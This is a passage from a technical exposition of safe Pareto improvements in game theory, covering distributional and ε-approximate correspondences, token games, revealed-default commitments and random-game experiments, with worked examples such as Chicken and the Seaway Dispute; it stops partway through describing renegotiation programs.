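These correspondences are max-closed if we order the outcomes alphabetically and numerically. If P resulted in a and Q in c, both R and S would have to result in 1, which the last assumption rules out. So a and c never occur together. Suppose a and d give every player a payoff of 1, while b and c give every player 0. Then replacing P with Q is safe, because it would make the players worse off only if a and c occurred together.

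The rules never exclude that pair. Chaining from P to Q through R allows it, since R's outcome could be 1, and chaining through S allows it too. The published proof goes wrong when it picks an outcome for each remaining game. It takes the highest outcome that a allows and the highest that c allows, and uses the lower of the two. For R, the highest outcomes are 2 and 3, so the proof picks 2, which c does not allow.

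We can repair the method by assuming that the harmful pair occurs and looking for a contradiction. Adding this assumption keeps the correspondences max-closed. As Oesterheld and Conitzer report, Peter Jeavons and Martin Cooper proved that applying the rules to max-closed constraints always reveals a contradiction if there is one. Here the rules force both R and S to be 1. Testing every harmful pair this way takes polynomial time, so Oesterheld and Conitzer are still right that safety can be decided quickly for max-closed correspondences. They use a similar proof by contradiction for a wider class, in which some outcomes have no order between them. They show that the rules alone can fail for this class.

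The rules yield every true conclusion for Assumptions 1 to 4, because these assumptions impose only simple constraints. Once we exclude the outcomes that cannot occur, Assumptions 1 to 3 only require two games to have the same outcome, or outcomes from matching groups of interchangeable outcomes. Assumption 4 adds conditionals such as "if Player 1 chooses H in one game, she chooses H in the other", and chaining these conditionals gives all their consequences for any two games.

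These methods are fast only when the correspondences are already listed. Someone who starts from payoff tables may first have to find the isomorphisms, so checking a ban can be hard even though it relies only on Assumptions 1 and 2.

### Infinitely many games

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if each game has finitely many outcomes, any correspondence that follows from an infinite set of assumptions also follows from finitely many of them. A proof of safety therefore needs only finitely many assumptions, even when the original players can assign any payoffs and so have infinitely many new games to choose from.

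To see why, suppose that no finite set of assumptions excludes every harmful pair of outcomes for G and G'. Since there are only finitely many such pairs, at least one is consistent with every finite set of assumptions. If we can list the games in a sequence, we can start from this pair and assign an outcome to each remaining game in turn, keeping the assignment consistent with every finite set of assumptions. The completed assignment satisfies all the assumptions, but someone loses from the change, so the change is not safe. If there are too many games to list, as when payoffs can be any real numbers, the result still holds if we assume the axiom of choice or a somewhat weaker principle.

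So if the rules are complete for every finite part of an infinite collection, they are complete for the whole collection. In particular, they yield everything that Assumptions 1 to 4 imply about infinitely many games. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to strengthen their 2022 NP-completeness result, which covered only SPIs provable with a particular list of rules. The result now covers every SPI of that kind that follows from the two standard assumptions, however it is proved.

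## When the correspondence holds only in distribution or with high probability

Every proof in the previous section assumes correspondences that hold with certainty, but the original players may know only something weaker. Their representatives may randomize, or may play isomorphic games isomorphically only most of the time. The guarantees still available to the original players depend on whether the correspondence holds in distribution or with high probability.

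Let φ be a Pareto-improving isomorphism from G to G', so that φ(a) is at least as good as a for every original player. Four claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | What it means | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Match in every case | Π(G') = φ(Π(G)) with certainty | No player does worse than she would have done in G |
| Match in distribution | For every outcome a, φ(a) is as likely in G' as a is in G | For every payoff x, each player is at least as likely to get x or more |
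| Match in belief | Each player thinks there is a match in distribution, using her own probabilities | No player expects to lose |
| Match up to ε | Π(G') = φ(Π(G)) except with probability at most ε | No player loses with probability above ε |

A match in every case implies a match in distribution and a match up to ε with ε = 0. A match in distribution does not guarantee that ε is small, because two games can have the same probabilities and still turn out differently. A match in belief concerns only what the players think, so it can hold or fail regardless of what the representatives would actually do.

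### Chicken played with dice

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace a game of Chicken with a copy in which each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The original also has the dominated action Concede, which we can leave out for now. They note that Chicken without Concede has an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6. The copy has the same equilibrium, because its best replies match. So suppose each representative rolls a die in private and dares on a six. The two dice can land in 36 ways:

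| Outcome | Rolls out of 36 | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | 1 | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 25 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 1's expected payoff is 96/36, or about 2.67, in Chicken and 138/36, or about 3.83, in the copy. (We can treat the copy's payoffs as fixed amounts, although the players would need lotteries to produce some of them.)

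Now suppose the representatives would roll afresh for the copy, so that the dice in one game tell us nothing about the dice in the other. There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 equally likely combinations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not count how often the copy does harm, but the table is enough to work it out. Player 1 gets less from the copy than she would have got from Chicken in these cases:

- She would have got 5 (5 rolls), and the copy gives her anything else (31 rolls), which makes 155 combinations.
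- She would have got 3 (25 rolls), and the copy ends in a crash (1 roll), which makes 25.
- She would have got 1 (5 rolls), and the copy ends in a crash (1 roll), which makes 5.

The total is 185 combinations, or 14.3%. Her largest possible loss is 7, when her payoff goes from 5 to −2. At least one of the two players loses in 335 combinations (25.8%), and the outcomes match in only 676 (52.2%). So the copy is not a safe Pareto improvement for these representatives, even though every outcome has the same probability in both games.

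### What a match in distribution still guarantees

Player 1's prospects do improve, and not only on average:

| Player 1 gets at least | Probability in Chicken | Probability in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/36 | 5/36 |
| 4 | 5/36 | 30/36 |
| 3 | 30/36 | 35/36 |
| 1 | 35/36 | 35/36 |
| −2 | 35/36 | 1 |
| −9 | 1 | 1 |

The copy is at least as good in every row, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. This follows from any match in distribution under a Pareto-improving φ, because the payoffs from G' then have the same distribution as the payoffs from φ(Π(G)), which are never lower than the payoffs from Π(G).

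The argument also works for probabilities other than 1/6. If Player 1's expected payoff in Chicken is x, her expected payoff in the copy is 0.5x + 2.5, which is (5 − x)/2 more. No outcome of Chicken gives her more than 5, so she never loses on average, whatever probabilities the representatives use. The original players therefore still don't need to forecast those probabilities.

These weaker assumptions no longer guarantee that a player won't regret the change. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) require that an improvement "incurs no regret in the worst-case", and here Player 1 has a 14.3% chance of doing worse than she would have done. This hardly matters to someone who judges a change by expected utility, since she couldn't have known in advance which combinations would be bad. She may even doubt that there is a fact about how dice would have landed in a game that nobody played. If there is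 no such fact, a match in distribution is the most anyone can claim.

The probabilities have to match for whole outcomes, though, not just for each representative's actions. Suppose that in Chicken the representatives would toss a shared coin to decide who dares, so that they never crash and each player expects 3. In the copy, each still dares half the time but decides independently. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and each player expects (−2 + 5 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5, so both are worse off on average.

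The source of the probabilities also matters, because a match in distribution that only reflects ignorance can disappear when someone learns more. Suppose the representatives do not randomize, and an observer thinks that one of them will dare and the other swerve, with each equally likely to be the one who dares. The observer thinks the same about the copy, so for the observer the two games match in distribution. But if Player 1 knows that her own representative would have dared in Chicken, and knows no more about the copy than the observer does, the change lowers her expected payoff from 5 to 4. A player with such private information may have good reason to refuse the change.

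Some of the rules for deriving correspondences also stop working. We can still chain matches in distribution between isomorphic games, because applying one isomorphism after another preserves the probabilities, but we can no longer intersect them. If two players of Rock-Paper-Scissors choose all three actions with equal probability, renaming Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock leaves every probability unchanged. The game therefore matches itself in distribution under this renaming and under the identity. Intersecting the two claims as before would lead us to conclude that no outcome can occur.

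### Using the same roll in both games

We can restore the match in every case by making each representative's choice depend on something that is the same in both games. Deterministic representatives who look only at rescaled payoffs do this automatically when the games have no interchangeable actions. Representatives who randomize can do it by rolling the die once, before anyone decides which game they will play. If Player 1's representative has rolled a six, she would dare in both Chicken and the copy.

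That leaves 36 cases to compare. Player 1 gains 7 in one of them, 2 in five and 1 in twenty-five, and in the remaining five her payoff stays at 5. The average gain is 42/36, or about 1.17, as before, but now nobody loses in any case. Each representative only has to use the same roll in both games. The two do not have to share a die or see each other's rolls.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's representatives who follow a book can also make random choices that match across the two games if the book contains a printed sequence of random actions. For the choices to match reliably, a representative must use the same entry in whichever game she plays. If she would use the tenth entry in one game and the eleventh in the other, her choices would match no more often than if she rolled a die separately for each game.

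Software can imitate the printed sequence by fixing the starting number, or seed, of its random number generator, but it must also translate random numbers into actions in the same way in both games. Suppose both representatives keep the same roll but dare on a six in Chicken and on a one in the copy. Player 1 then loses in 6 of the 36 cases, or 16.7%, which is slightly worse than if they had rolled again. A program could make this mistake by listing the actions in a different order. It could also draw one random number for each available action, so that the presence of Concede would shift all the later draws. A program avoids both problems if it removes dominated actions and puts the rest in a standard order before drawing any random numbers.

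We could also count the mixed strategy itself as an action, though Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this cumbersome. If we add "dare with probability 1/6" to both games as an action, with its expected payoffs in the table, a representative who would choose it in Chicken would also choose it in the copy. Outcomes then match in every case, but each outcome is a pair of lotteries, so we are guaranteed only that neither player's expected payoff falls, which a match in distribution already guaranteed.

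The problem does not arise in the same way when players build the correspondence into their programs, as in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. The paper restricts its proofs to deterministic programs for simplicity and calls the extension to random ones straightforward. Its programs start from the default outcome, so any random draw that produces that outcome can also determine its replacement.

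### Players with conflicting beliefs

The original players choose between the games before anyone plays, so they have to act on what they believe. Each may have her own probabilities. Write Pᵢ(a) for the probability that player i gives to outcome a in the original game. If she gives φ(a) the same probability in the new game, the change raises her expected payoff by

Σₐ Pᵢ(a) [uᵢ(φ(a)) − uᵢ(a)],

where every term in the sum is at least zero. The formula contains only player i's own probabilities, so it does not matter whether the others agree with her.

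Suppose each player of Chicken thinks there is a 90% chance that she will dare while the other swerves, a 5% chance that both will swerve and a 5% chance of a crash. Each expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.2 from Chicken and 4.6 from the copy. They cannot both be right, since at most one of them can dare while the other swerves, but both expect to gain 0.4 from switching to the copy. No fixed division would give both players what they expect from Chicken, because their expectations add up to 8.4 and no outcome of the game gives them more than 8 in total, even if they use Concede and pay each other.

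Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead use such beliefs to choose among several safe changes. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, they define a "subjective" measure of total welfare that adds up the players' expected payoffs, each calculated from that player's own beliefs. Their algorithms can maximize this measure efficiently when token games may use lotteries. The measure can exceed any total the players could actually receive. With the beliefs above, it is 9.2 for the copy, although no outcome of the copy gives the two players more than 8 together. Mistaken beliefs can lead the players to pick a less useful change, but not an unsafe one, because safety does not depend on these beliefs.

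A match in belief gives no such protection. If both players wrongly believe that their representatives will play the copy as they would play the original game, both will welcome the copy and one of them may end up worse off. A player can also wrongly refuse the copy. Suppose Player 1 is certain that she would dare and Player 2 would swerve in Chicken, but fears that Player 2 will be bolder in the copy, where a crash is less harmful. If she thinks he will dare with probability q, she expects 5 − 7q from daring in the copy and 4 − q from swerving. For any q above zero, both are less than the 5 she expects from Chicken, so she will refuse the copy even if the representatives' play in the two games would have matched in every case.

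One can answer that the copy is isomorphic to Chicken, so it gives Player 2 no more reason to dare than the original game did. Player 1's fear therefore needs another basis, such as evidence that Player 2's representative reacts to the size of the losses and ignores the gains.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* also distinguishes being better off after a change from wanting it beforehand. In one example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each person has a different favorite time slot, which gives them 3 and the other person 1. A third slot gives each of them 1, and failing to meet gives them both 0. If both are confident that the other will yield, both insist on their favorite slot and they don't meet. Programs that fall back on the third slot after a disagreement would leave both better off, however wrong their beliefs were.

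Yet a player might refuse to use such a program because she fears that others will bargain harder against someone who accepts a fallback. The paper rules this out by assuming each player is certain that, when two programs fail to agree on a fallback, the other program will respond to hers as it would have responded to her default. If the players also prefer renegotiation whenever it makes no difference to their expected payoff, each of them will want some version of it. This assumption is similar to the match in belief for the copy of Chicken, since both require a player to believe that accepting the change will not alter how the other side behaves.

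### A small probability of failure

Suppose now that the representatives match in every case except with probability at most ε. When they match, Player 1 never loses from the copy of Chicken. When they do not, the worst that can happen is that she gets −2 instead of 5. Her expected change in payoff is therefore at least

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (−2 − 5) = −7ε.

With ε = 1%, Player 1 loses at most 0.07 on average. This bound holds for any default distribution, and we cannot improve it without further information, because some cases reach it. If the representatives would certainly have reached (Dare, Swerve) in Chicken, Player 1 gains nothing when the correspondence holds, and she loses exactly 7ε on average if every failure is a crash.

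By the same reasoning, a player's expected loss in any pair of games is at most ε times the difference between her best possible payoff in the original and her worst possible payoff in the replacement. In the Demand Game, this gives Aliceland a bound of 2ε. The bounds are larger if ε must also cover failures of the assumption about dominated actions. Player 1 would have got 8 from Chicken if Player 2's representative had conceded, so her bound rises to 10ε. In the Demand Game, Aliceland would have got 5 against an unarmed neighbour, so its bound rises to 5ε.

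Error bounds also add up along a chain of correspondences. If one step fails with probability at most ε₁ and the next with probability at most ε₂, the chain fails with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. The derivation for the Demand Game removes four dominated actions and then applies one isomorphism. If each of the five steps fails with probability at most 1%, the whole derivation fails with probability at most 5%. Intersecting two correspondences also adds their error bounds, whereas inverting or coarsening a correspondence does not increase its error.

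Once we allow the correspondence to fail, the copy no longer meets the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which requires that nobody be worse off under any Π that fits the assumptions. Some admissible Π now takes the players from (Dare, Swerve) to a crash, so Player 1's expected payoff can fall, and even a small expected loss violates the definition. In the case with dice, her expected payoff does not fall under any admissible Π.

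Whether Player 1 should accept then depends on how much she would gain when the representatives match, which depends on the default. If they would have played the equilibrium with dice, she gains 7/6 on average from a perfect match. Each failure leaves her at most 7 worse off than a match would, so she comes out ahead on average as long as ε is below 1/6. If she expects to win 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, her expected gain is only 0.4, and she can be sure of coming out ahead on average only if ε is below about 5.7%. If she is certain of winning, she has nothing to gain, and a failure can only hurt her. The players therefore need to forecast how their representatives would play by default, which safe Pareto improvements were supposed to make unnecessary.

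### Leaving room for failures

A different copy of Chicken avoids this problem when ε is small. Suppose the players add 1 to every payoff instead of moving it halfway towards 5. The payoffes become −8 each for a crash, 6 and 2 if only Player 1 dares, 2 and 6 if only Player 2 does, and 4 each if neither does. This is feasible because Concede still allows them to share a total of 8. Both players now gain 1 whenever the representatives match, whatever the outcome. A failure lowers Player 1's payoff by at most 14 compared with a match, from 6 to −8. Her expected gain is therefore at least 1 − 14ε, which is positive for any ε below 1/14, or about 7.1%. She can calculate this bound without forecasting the default.

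The drawback is a worse crash. Once ε exceeds 1/7, the copy that halves the differences has the better worst-case bound, although neither bound is reassuring by then. Many games also don't allow a gain in every outcome. In the Demand Game, a country that wins the desert gets 2 and the other gets 0. No outcome gives them more than 2 in total, so any gain for one would have to come from the other or from outside.

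The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar allowance for failure in its work on threats. A surrogate threat is a threat to do something that leaves the threatener worse off but doesn't harm what the target originally cared about, such as destroying an object that the target has told its agent to value. The target aims for what the group calls concession equivalence, which means being as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one. The group calls the resulting arrangement an "(approximate) SPI".

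For example, suppose a threatener demands something worth 10 to him, and the target concedes 60% of the time. He would lose 4 by carrying out the real threat and 2 by carrying out the surrogate. He therefore expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 from the real threat and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 from the surrogate. Even if he doubts that the target will concede as often to the surrogate, he prefers it as long as he puts the probability of concession above about 53%. The group proposes using the smaller loss in this way, to compensate the threatener for the risk when equivalence is not fully credible.

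Only the probability of conceding has to match here. If the target's decisions about the two threats are independent, there is a 24% chance that it would have conceded to the real threat but refuses the surrogate. In that case, the threatener gets −2 instead of 10. He gains on average, but using the surrogate is not safe for him under the original definition.

### Estimating the probability of failure

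Safe Pareto improvements are meant for people who cannot or will not assign probabilities, but anyone who relies on the correspondence failing with only a small probability ε has to assign at least that one. This is a single number rather than a forecast of every outcome, so players who disagree about who would win Chicken might still agree that their representatives would play a copy of the game the same way as the original. They would need some evidence for that claim.

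If the representatives are software, the original players could have identical copies play Chicken and the replacement game, then count the mismatches. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials without a mismatch would show with 95% confidence that ε is below about 1%. But the same trials would also show how often each side wins Chicken, so the original players could forecast the default outcome directly and negotiate a deal based on that forecast.

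They might prefer not to see the forecast, since it would strengthen one side's claims, so they could ask a neutral tester to publish only the number of mismatches. They could instead test the representatives on other games, but they would then have to assume that mismatches are no more common in the game they care about.

Inspecting the programs may work better than counting mismatches. If the code discards labels and rescales payoffs before doing anything else, the original players have a reason to expect a match without learning who would win. The remaining ε is then mostly the probability that they have misunderstood the code. If representatives slip independently in 1% of games, a hundred games will contain about one mismatch, whereas a 1% chance that the original players are wrong about how the representatives reason means there will most likely be no mismatches, but there may be a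 great many if they are wrong.

Disagreement about ε can also bring back the bargaining the method was meant to avoid. A player who expects to win Chicken gains least from the copy and has the most to lose if it fails, so she has a reason to exaggerate the risk of failure and ask for compensation before she agrees.

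## Token games and commitments based on revealed default play

The replacement for the Demand Game works only if the commissions treat a harmless clash of leaders as if it were a war. Two other designs avoid such invented payoffs. In a token game, the players make announcements and commit to carrying out real actions that depend on them. In a default-conditional commitment, the players reveal what they would have done in the original game and commit to doing something better instead. The three designs ask different things of those who play:

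| | Delegation | Token game | Revealed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the players try to maximize | payoffs assigned by the original players | their real payoffs | their real payoffs, when they choose the default |
| What others must be able to check | that the representatives really pursue the assigned payoffs | that each player took the agreed action | what each player would have done |
| Condition on the new payoffs | no worse than the matching old ones | no worse, and a rescaling of the old ones | no worse than the matching old ones |

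### How a token game works

Sauerberg and Oesterheld designed their token games around commitments that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do. To set one up, the players agree on a list of tokens for each player and attach a lottery over outcomes of the original game G to every combination of tokens. The game then has three steps:

1. Each player privately writes down a token, and all of them reveal their tokens at once.
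2. A shared random draw picks one outcome from the lottery attached to that combination.
3. Each player takes the action that belongs to this outcome in G.

A function Ψ assigns each token outcome t a lottery Ψ(t) over the outcomes of G, and the players' payoffs from t are the expected payoffs u(Ψ(t)). To draw from the lottery together, the players can use a public coin toss or combine strings of random bits that each of them submits. A court can then enforce the agreement, or the players can rely on their reputations. None of this requires observing how a player reasons, so the original players can play the token game themselves.

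The safety argument still needs the two standard assumptions that players ignore dominated actions in the original game and that they choose tokens as they would have chosen the matching actions. Because the players play for real payoffs, the token game is isomorphic to the reduced original only if each player's expected payoffs change from v to mv + b, where m is positive and both m and b are the same for every outcome. In delegation, only the assigned payoffs have to fit this pattern, so the true payoffs can improve unevenly.

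### The Seaway Dispute

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example, two countries claim a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each country claims either the full passage (F), including the part inside the other's territory, or only the disputed part (P). It makes the claim either with its navy (N) or by announcement (A).

| | Country 2 plays PA | Country 2 plays PN | Country 2 plays FA | Country 2 plays FN |
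|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 plays PA** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **Country 1 plays PN** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **Country 1 plays FA** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 2, 2 | −1, 8 |
| **Country 1 plays FN** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 8, −1 | −50, −50 |

PA strictly dominates FA and FN, so the reduced game is the top left corner, another version of Chicken. Suppose each country expects to send its navy while the other makes an announcement, and so expects a payoff of 5. No agreement on a single lottery can give both countries 5, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total.

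They can still agree on a token game in which every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2:

| Default outcome | Payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery that produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% (PA, PA), 40% (FN, FA), 40% (FA, FN) |
| PN, PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 (FN, FA), 1/3 (FA, FN) |
| PA, PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 (FN, FA), 2/3 (FA, FN) |
| PN, PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 1/2 (PA, PA), 1/2 (PN, PN) |

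Neither country does worse in any row. The countries would never claim the full passage by default, but those claims make the improvement possible because (FN, FA) and (FA, FN) have the highest total payoff in the game.

An earlier version of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper gave the token payoff for conflict as −5.5 instead of −4. A lottery can produce −5.5, but the formula gives 0.6 × (−10) + 2 = −4, the figure in the version published at the AAAI conference. The difference matters for safety. In the original game, a country does better by sending its navy if it thinks the probability that the other will send its own is below 3/13, or about 23%. The threshold is the same in the token game with −4, but drops to about 19% with −5.5. A country that put the probability at 21% would then send its navy in the original game but choose the token for an announcement. If the other country made an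 announcement in both games, the first country's payoff would fall from 5 to 3.2.

Even the correct token game guarantees its payoffs only in expectation. Suppose Country 1 would have won the disputed part and received 5. In the token game it gets 8 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. No safer lottery is available, because only (FN, FA) and (FA, FN) reach the total of 7 that this token outcome requires. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that players can get their token payoffs exactly if each combination of tokens leads to a single outcome, but that this restriction allows far fewer token games.

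The lotteries also depend heavily on enforcement. When the draw picks (FN, FA), Country 2 has to claim the full passage by announcement and accept −1, even though it would get 10 if it broke the agreement and claimed only the disputed part. War also remains possible in the token game. If both countries choose the token for a naval claim, they have to fight with probability 1/2. In the Demand Game's replacement, by contrast, a clash of leaders does no harm.

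The kind of delegation used in the Demand Game cannot improve the Seaway Dispute. The only outcome at least as good for both countries as (PA, PN) is (PA, PN) itself, and the same is true of (PN, PA). An SPI would therefore have to leave all four actions in the reduced game as they are. Token games without lotteries fail for the same reason.

### Why two Pareto-optimal payoffs rule out a token game

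The reverse is true in the Demand Game, where delegation gives an SPI but a token game cannot, even with lotteries. This follows from a theorem by Sauerberg and Oesterheld about two-player games. If the reduced game contains two or more Pareto-optimal pairs of payoffs, no token game is an isomorphism SPI. A pair is Pareto-optimal here if no lottery over the outcomes of the full game gives one player more without giving the other less.

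To see why, let v and w be two different Pareto-optimal pairs. A safe token game has to replace v with something at least as good for both players. Since v is Pareto-optimal, the only possibility is v itself, and likewise for w. So for Player 1,

m₁v₁ + b₁ = v₁ and m₁w₁ + b₁ = w₁.

Subtracting gives m₁(v₁ − w₁) = v₁ − w₁. The numbers v₁ and w₁ must differ, because otherwise the pair that gave Player 2 more would be an improvement on the other. Therefore m₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0. The same argument applies to Player 2, so no payoff can change.

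In the reduced Demand Game, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are all Pareto-optimal, since no outcome of the full game gives the countries more than 2 in total. The token counterpart of war therefore has to give each country −3. With delegation, the parliaments can keep −3 in the commissions' instructions while the true payoff rises to 1. In the Seaway Dispute, (5, 0) and (0, 5) are Pareto-optimal within the reduced game, but lotteries over the full game can give (5, 2) and (2, 5), so the theorem does not apply.

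With three players, the argument can fail for one of them. For example, suppose the only two Pareto-optimal outcomes have payoffs (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5). Because Player 3 gets 5 in both, these outcomes fix only one of her payoffs. A token game might then move her lower payoffs closer to 5 without changing the other players' payoffs.

If a two-player reduced game has no Pareto-optimal payoffs, a token SPI exists, because each payoff can move a small fraction of the way towards the player's highest payoff in the full game. If there is exactly one Pareto-optimal pair, it has to stay fixed. A player cannot gain if her payoff in that pair is neither her best nor her worst in the reduced game, because a scale factor below 1 would lower her payoffs above the fixed one, and a scale factor above 1 would lower her payoffs below it.

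### Burning, payments and outside bettors

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld allow three further kinds of commitment. The first is to destroy some of one's own utility, which can help both players reach a safe Pareto improvement. In one of their games, the outcome (6, 2) is Pareto-optimal and has to stay fixed. Since 2 is an intermediate payoff for Player 2, all his payoffs have to stay fixed too. Player 1's can move halfway towards 6, which turns (4, 0) into (5, 0). Another outcome pays (5, 5), but no lottery pays (5, 0). If the players choose (5, 5) and Player 2 burns his 5, they get (5, 0). Burning makes the token game match the original, so Player 1 gains and Player 2 is no worse off than he would have been.

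The second is to make payments to each other, as in the earlier versions of Chicken with side payments. Only outcomes with the highest total payoff in the full game then have to stay fixed, because any other outcome can be improved by moving to one with a higher total and using payments to divide it. This helps in many games, but not in the Demand Game. Three of its four reduced outcomes already have the highest total, 2, and each country's payoff differs across those three.

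The third is to involve an outsider. The players create a security that pays its holder the difference between the highest total payoff in the game and the total payoff of the outcome they would otherwise have produced. They sell it before the token game and split the proceeds equally. This solves the problem in the Demand Game. If the tokens match anything but war, the countries get the usual payoffs and the security pays nothing. If the tokens match war, both countries refrain, get 1 each, and pay the holder 4 each. This leaves each with −3, as the isomorphism requires. A buyer who thinks the countries will play the equilibrium with randomized demands expects war with probability 1/16, so the security is worth 8 × 1/16 = 0.5. At that price, each country gains 0.25 whatever happens.

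The buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money, but the countries don't need a forecast. They must, however, ensure that the sale doesn't change how they play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the countries make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by making war more likely. They also assume that the buyer cannot influence play and that the countries learn nothing from the price, which an escrow account can keep hidden until they have played.

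### Experiments on random games

To compare these designs, Sauerberg and Oesterheld used the 350,000 random games from their test of mixed dominance. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and for this comparison they removed only actions strictly dominated by a single other action. For each game and each type of commitment, they recorded whether an SPI exists and how much the best one raises the two players' combined payoff. Since nobody knows how the games would be played, they measured this gain as if all outcomes of the reduced game were equally likely.

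Games without an SPI count as zero in the average gains below. The last column gives the share of all games in which an SPI exists but only one player can gain.

| Commitment | Games with an SPI | Average gain | Only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0% |
| One agreed lottery, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 1.0% |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 2.6% |
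| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 33.0% |
| Delegation | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0% |
| Delegation, with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 0% |
| Delegation, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0% |

If agreeing on a single lottery is an SPI, some token game is also an SPI, because the players can move every payoff slightly towards that lottery. The first and third rows therefore imply that only 1.5% of the games need a token game that relies on isomorphic play. In the other 7.5%, the players could agree on a lottery that is at least as good for both as any outcome they might have reached by default. With payments, the share of games that need isomorphic play rises to about 36%.

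Most of the additional SPIs that payments make possible help only one player. In random games, a single outcome almost always has the highest total payoff. If that outcome survives the removal of dominated actions, it has to stay fixed, and a player can gain only if it gives her the best or worst payoff she can get in the reduced game. Often this holds for only one of the two players. The other then has no reason to refuse the agreement or to put effort into it.

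When several SPIs exist, the players may disagree about which one to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that this is rare with delegation. Both players can gain in 6.4% of the games, and their favorite SPIs differ in only 0.2%. With plain token games, the favorites differ in 3.2% of all games. Adding payments makes more agreements possible but also gives the players more to bargain over, and their favorites then differ in 8.4% of all games.

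A second set of 70,000 games with normally distributed payoffs produced a similar ranking. The percentages depend on drawing payoffs independently, but real disputes have more structure. In both the Demand Game and the Seaway Dispute, for instance, the conflict the players want to avoid is bad for both. The Demand Game has a delegation SPI but no token SPI, even with payments, although token games with payments were by far the most successful design in the experiments.

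### Using the default as the input

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study players who can credibly reveal their default actions. All the players together choose a function Ψ from outcomes of G to outcomes or lotteries, and commit to play Ψ(a) if their default would have been a. Call the resulting interaction G^Ψ. Then

G ∼Ψ G^Ψ

holds by construction. Nobody chooses again after the defaults are known, so there is no second game in which the players might behave differently. If Ψ(a) is at least as good as a for everyone, the change is safe relative to those defaults.

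In the Demand Game, the countries could agree that both will refrain if both would have demanded with an army, and that otherwise they will do what they would have done. They would then get 1 each instead of going to war, and a country that would have won the desert would still win it. This agreement requires no invented payoffs or isomorphism. It also doesn't change the outcomes in which only one side has an army, so its safety doesn't depend on the assumption about dominated actions. In the Seaway Dispute, the countries could replace a naval war with an even chance of (FN, FA) or (FA, FN), which gives each country 3.5 on average instead of the token game's −4.

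With this kind of commitment, an SPI exists whenever the reduced game contains an outcome the players can improve. The assumption about dominated actions matters here only for deciding which improvements could make a difference.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call revealing the default a strong requirement, but give two cases in which a player could meet it. She might be known to copy a certain public figure's strategy, or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. She can then commit to a function of that strategy or recommendation before anyone knows what it will be, and others can later check that she kept the commitment.

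A mere statement about one's default is not enough. Suppose the two countries in the Demand Game just report whether they would have demanded (D) or refrained (R) with an army, and then follow the agreement:

| | Bobbesia reports D | Bobbesia reports R |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland reports D** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland reports R** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Reporting D now strictly dominates reporting R, because the agreement has removed the danger of war. Both countries report D and get 1 each, so a country that would have won the desert gets 1 instead of 2. A plain ban on armies has the same effect. The reports make the arrangement a token game whose payoffs are not a rescaling of the original payoffs.

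### When only one player reveals a default

If only one player can reveal her default, the others still have to respond to her commitment, so the correspondence no longer holds by construction. Sauerberg and Oesterheld return to the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two robots choose projects and the first may steal a resource. Player 1 commits not to steal, and to pick the same project she would have picked while stealing. She doesn't have to give a robot altered payoffs, because she copies her choice of project from the default.

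Player 2 now has no reason to control access to the resource, but he still has to choose a project. The argument assumes that he will choose as he would have in the reduced original game, because his payoffs in the two situations differ only by a scale factor and a constant. This is a version of the isomorphism assumption that ignores Player 1's payoffs. It is plausible because Player 2 faces the same uncertainty about Player 1's project as before.

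Ignoring Player 1's payoffs means that one way of matching old actions to new ones can make her better off while another could make her worse off, which Lemma 4 rules out for ordinary isomorphisms. Suppose Player 2 has two actions and is indifferent between them both before and after the commitment. Either old action could then correspond to either new one. If Player 1 gets 1 or 2 before and 1.5 or 2.5 after, she gains when 1 is matched with 1.5 and 2 with 2.5, but under the other matching her payoff may fall from 2 to 1.5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require every matching consistent with the other players' payoffs to be an improvement.

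### Programs that renegotiate

Software can reveal its default by revealing its code. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary default program and a renegotiation function, which maps each outcome to one at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

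1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against it and stops.
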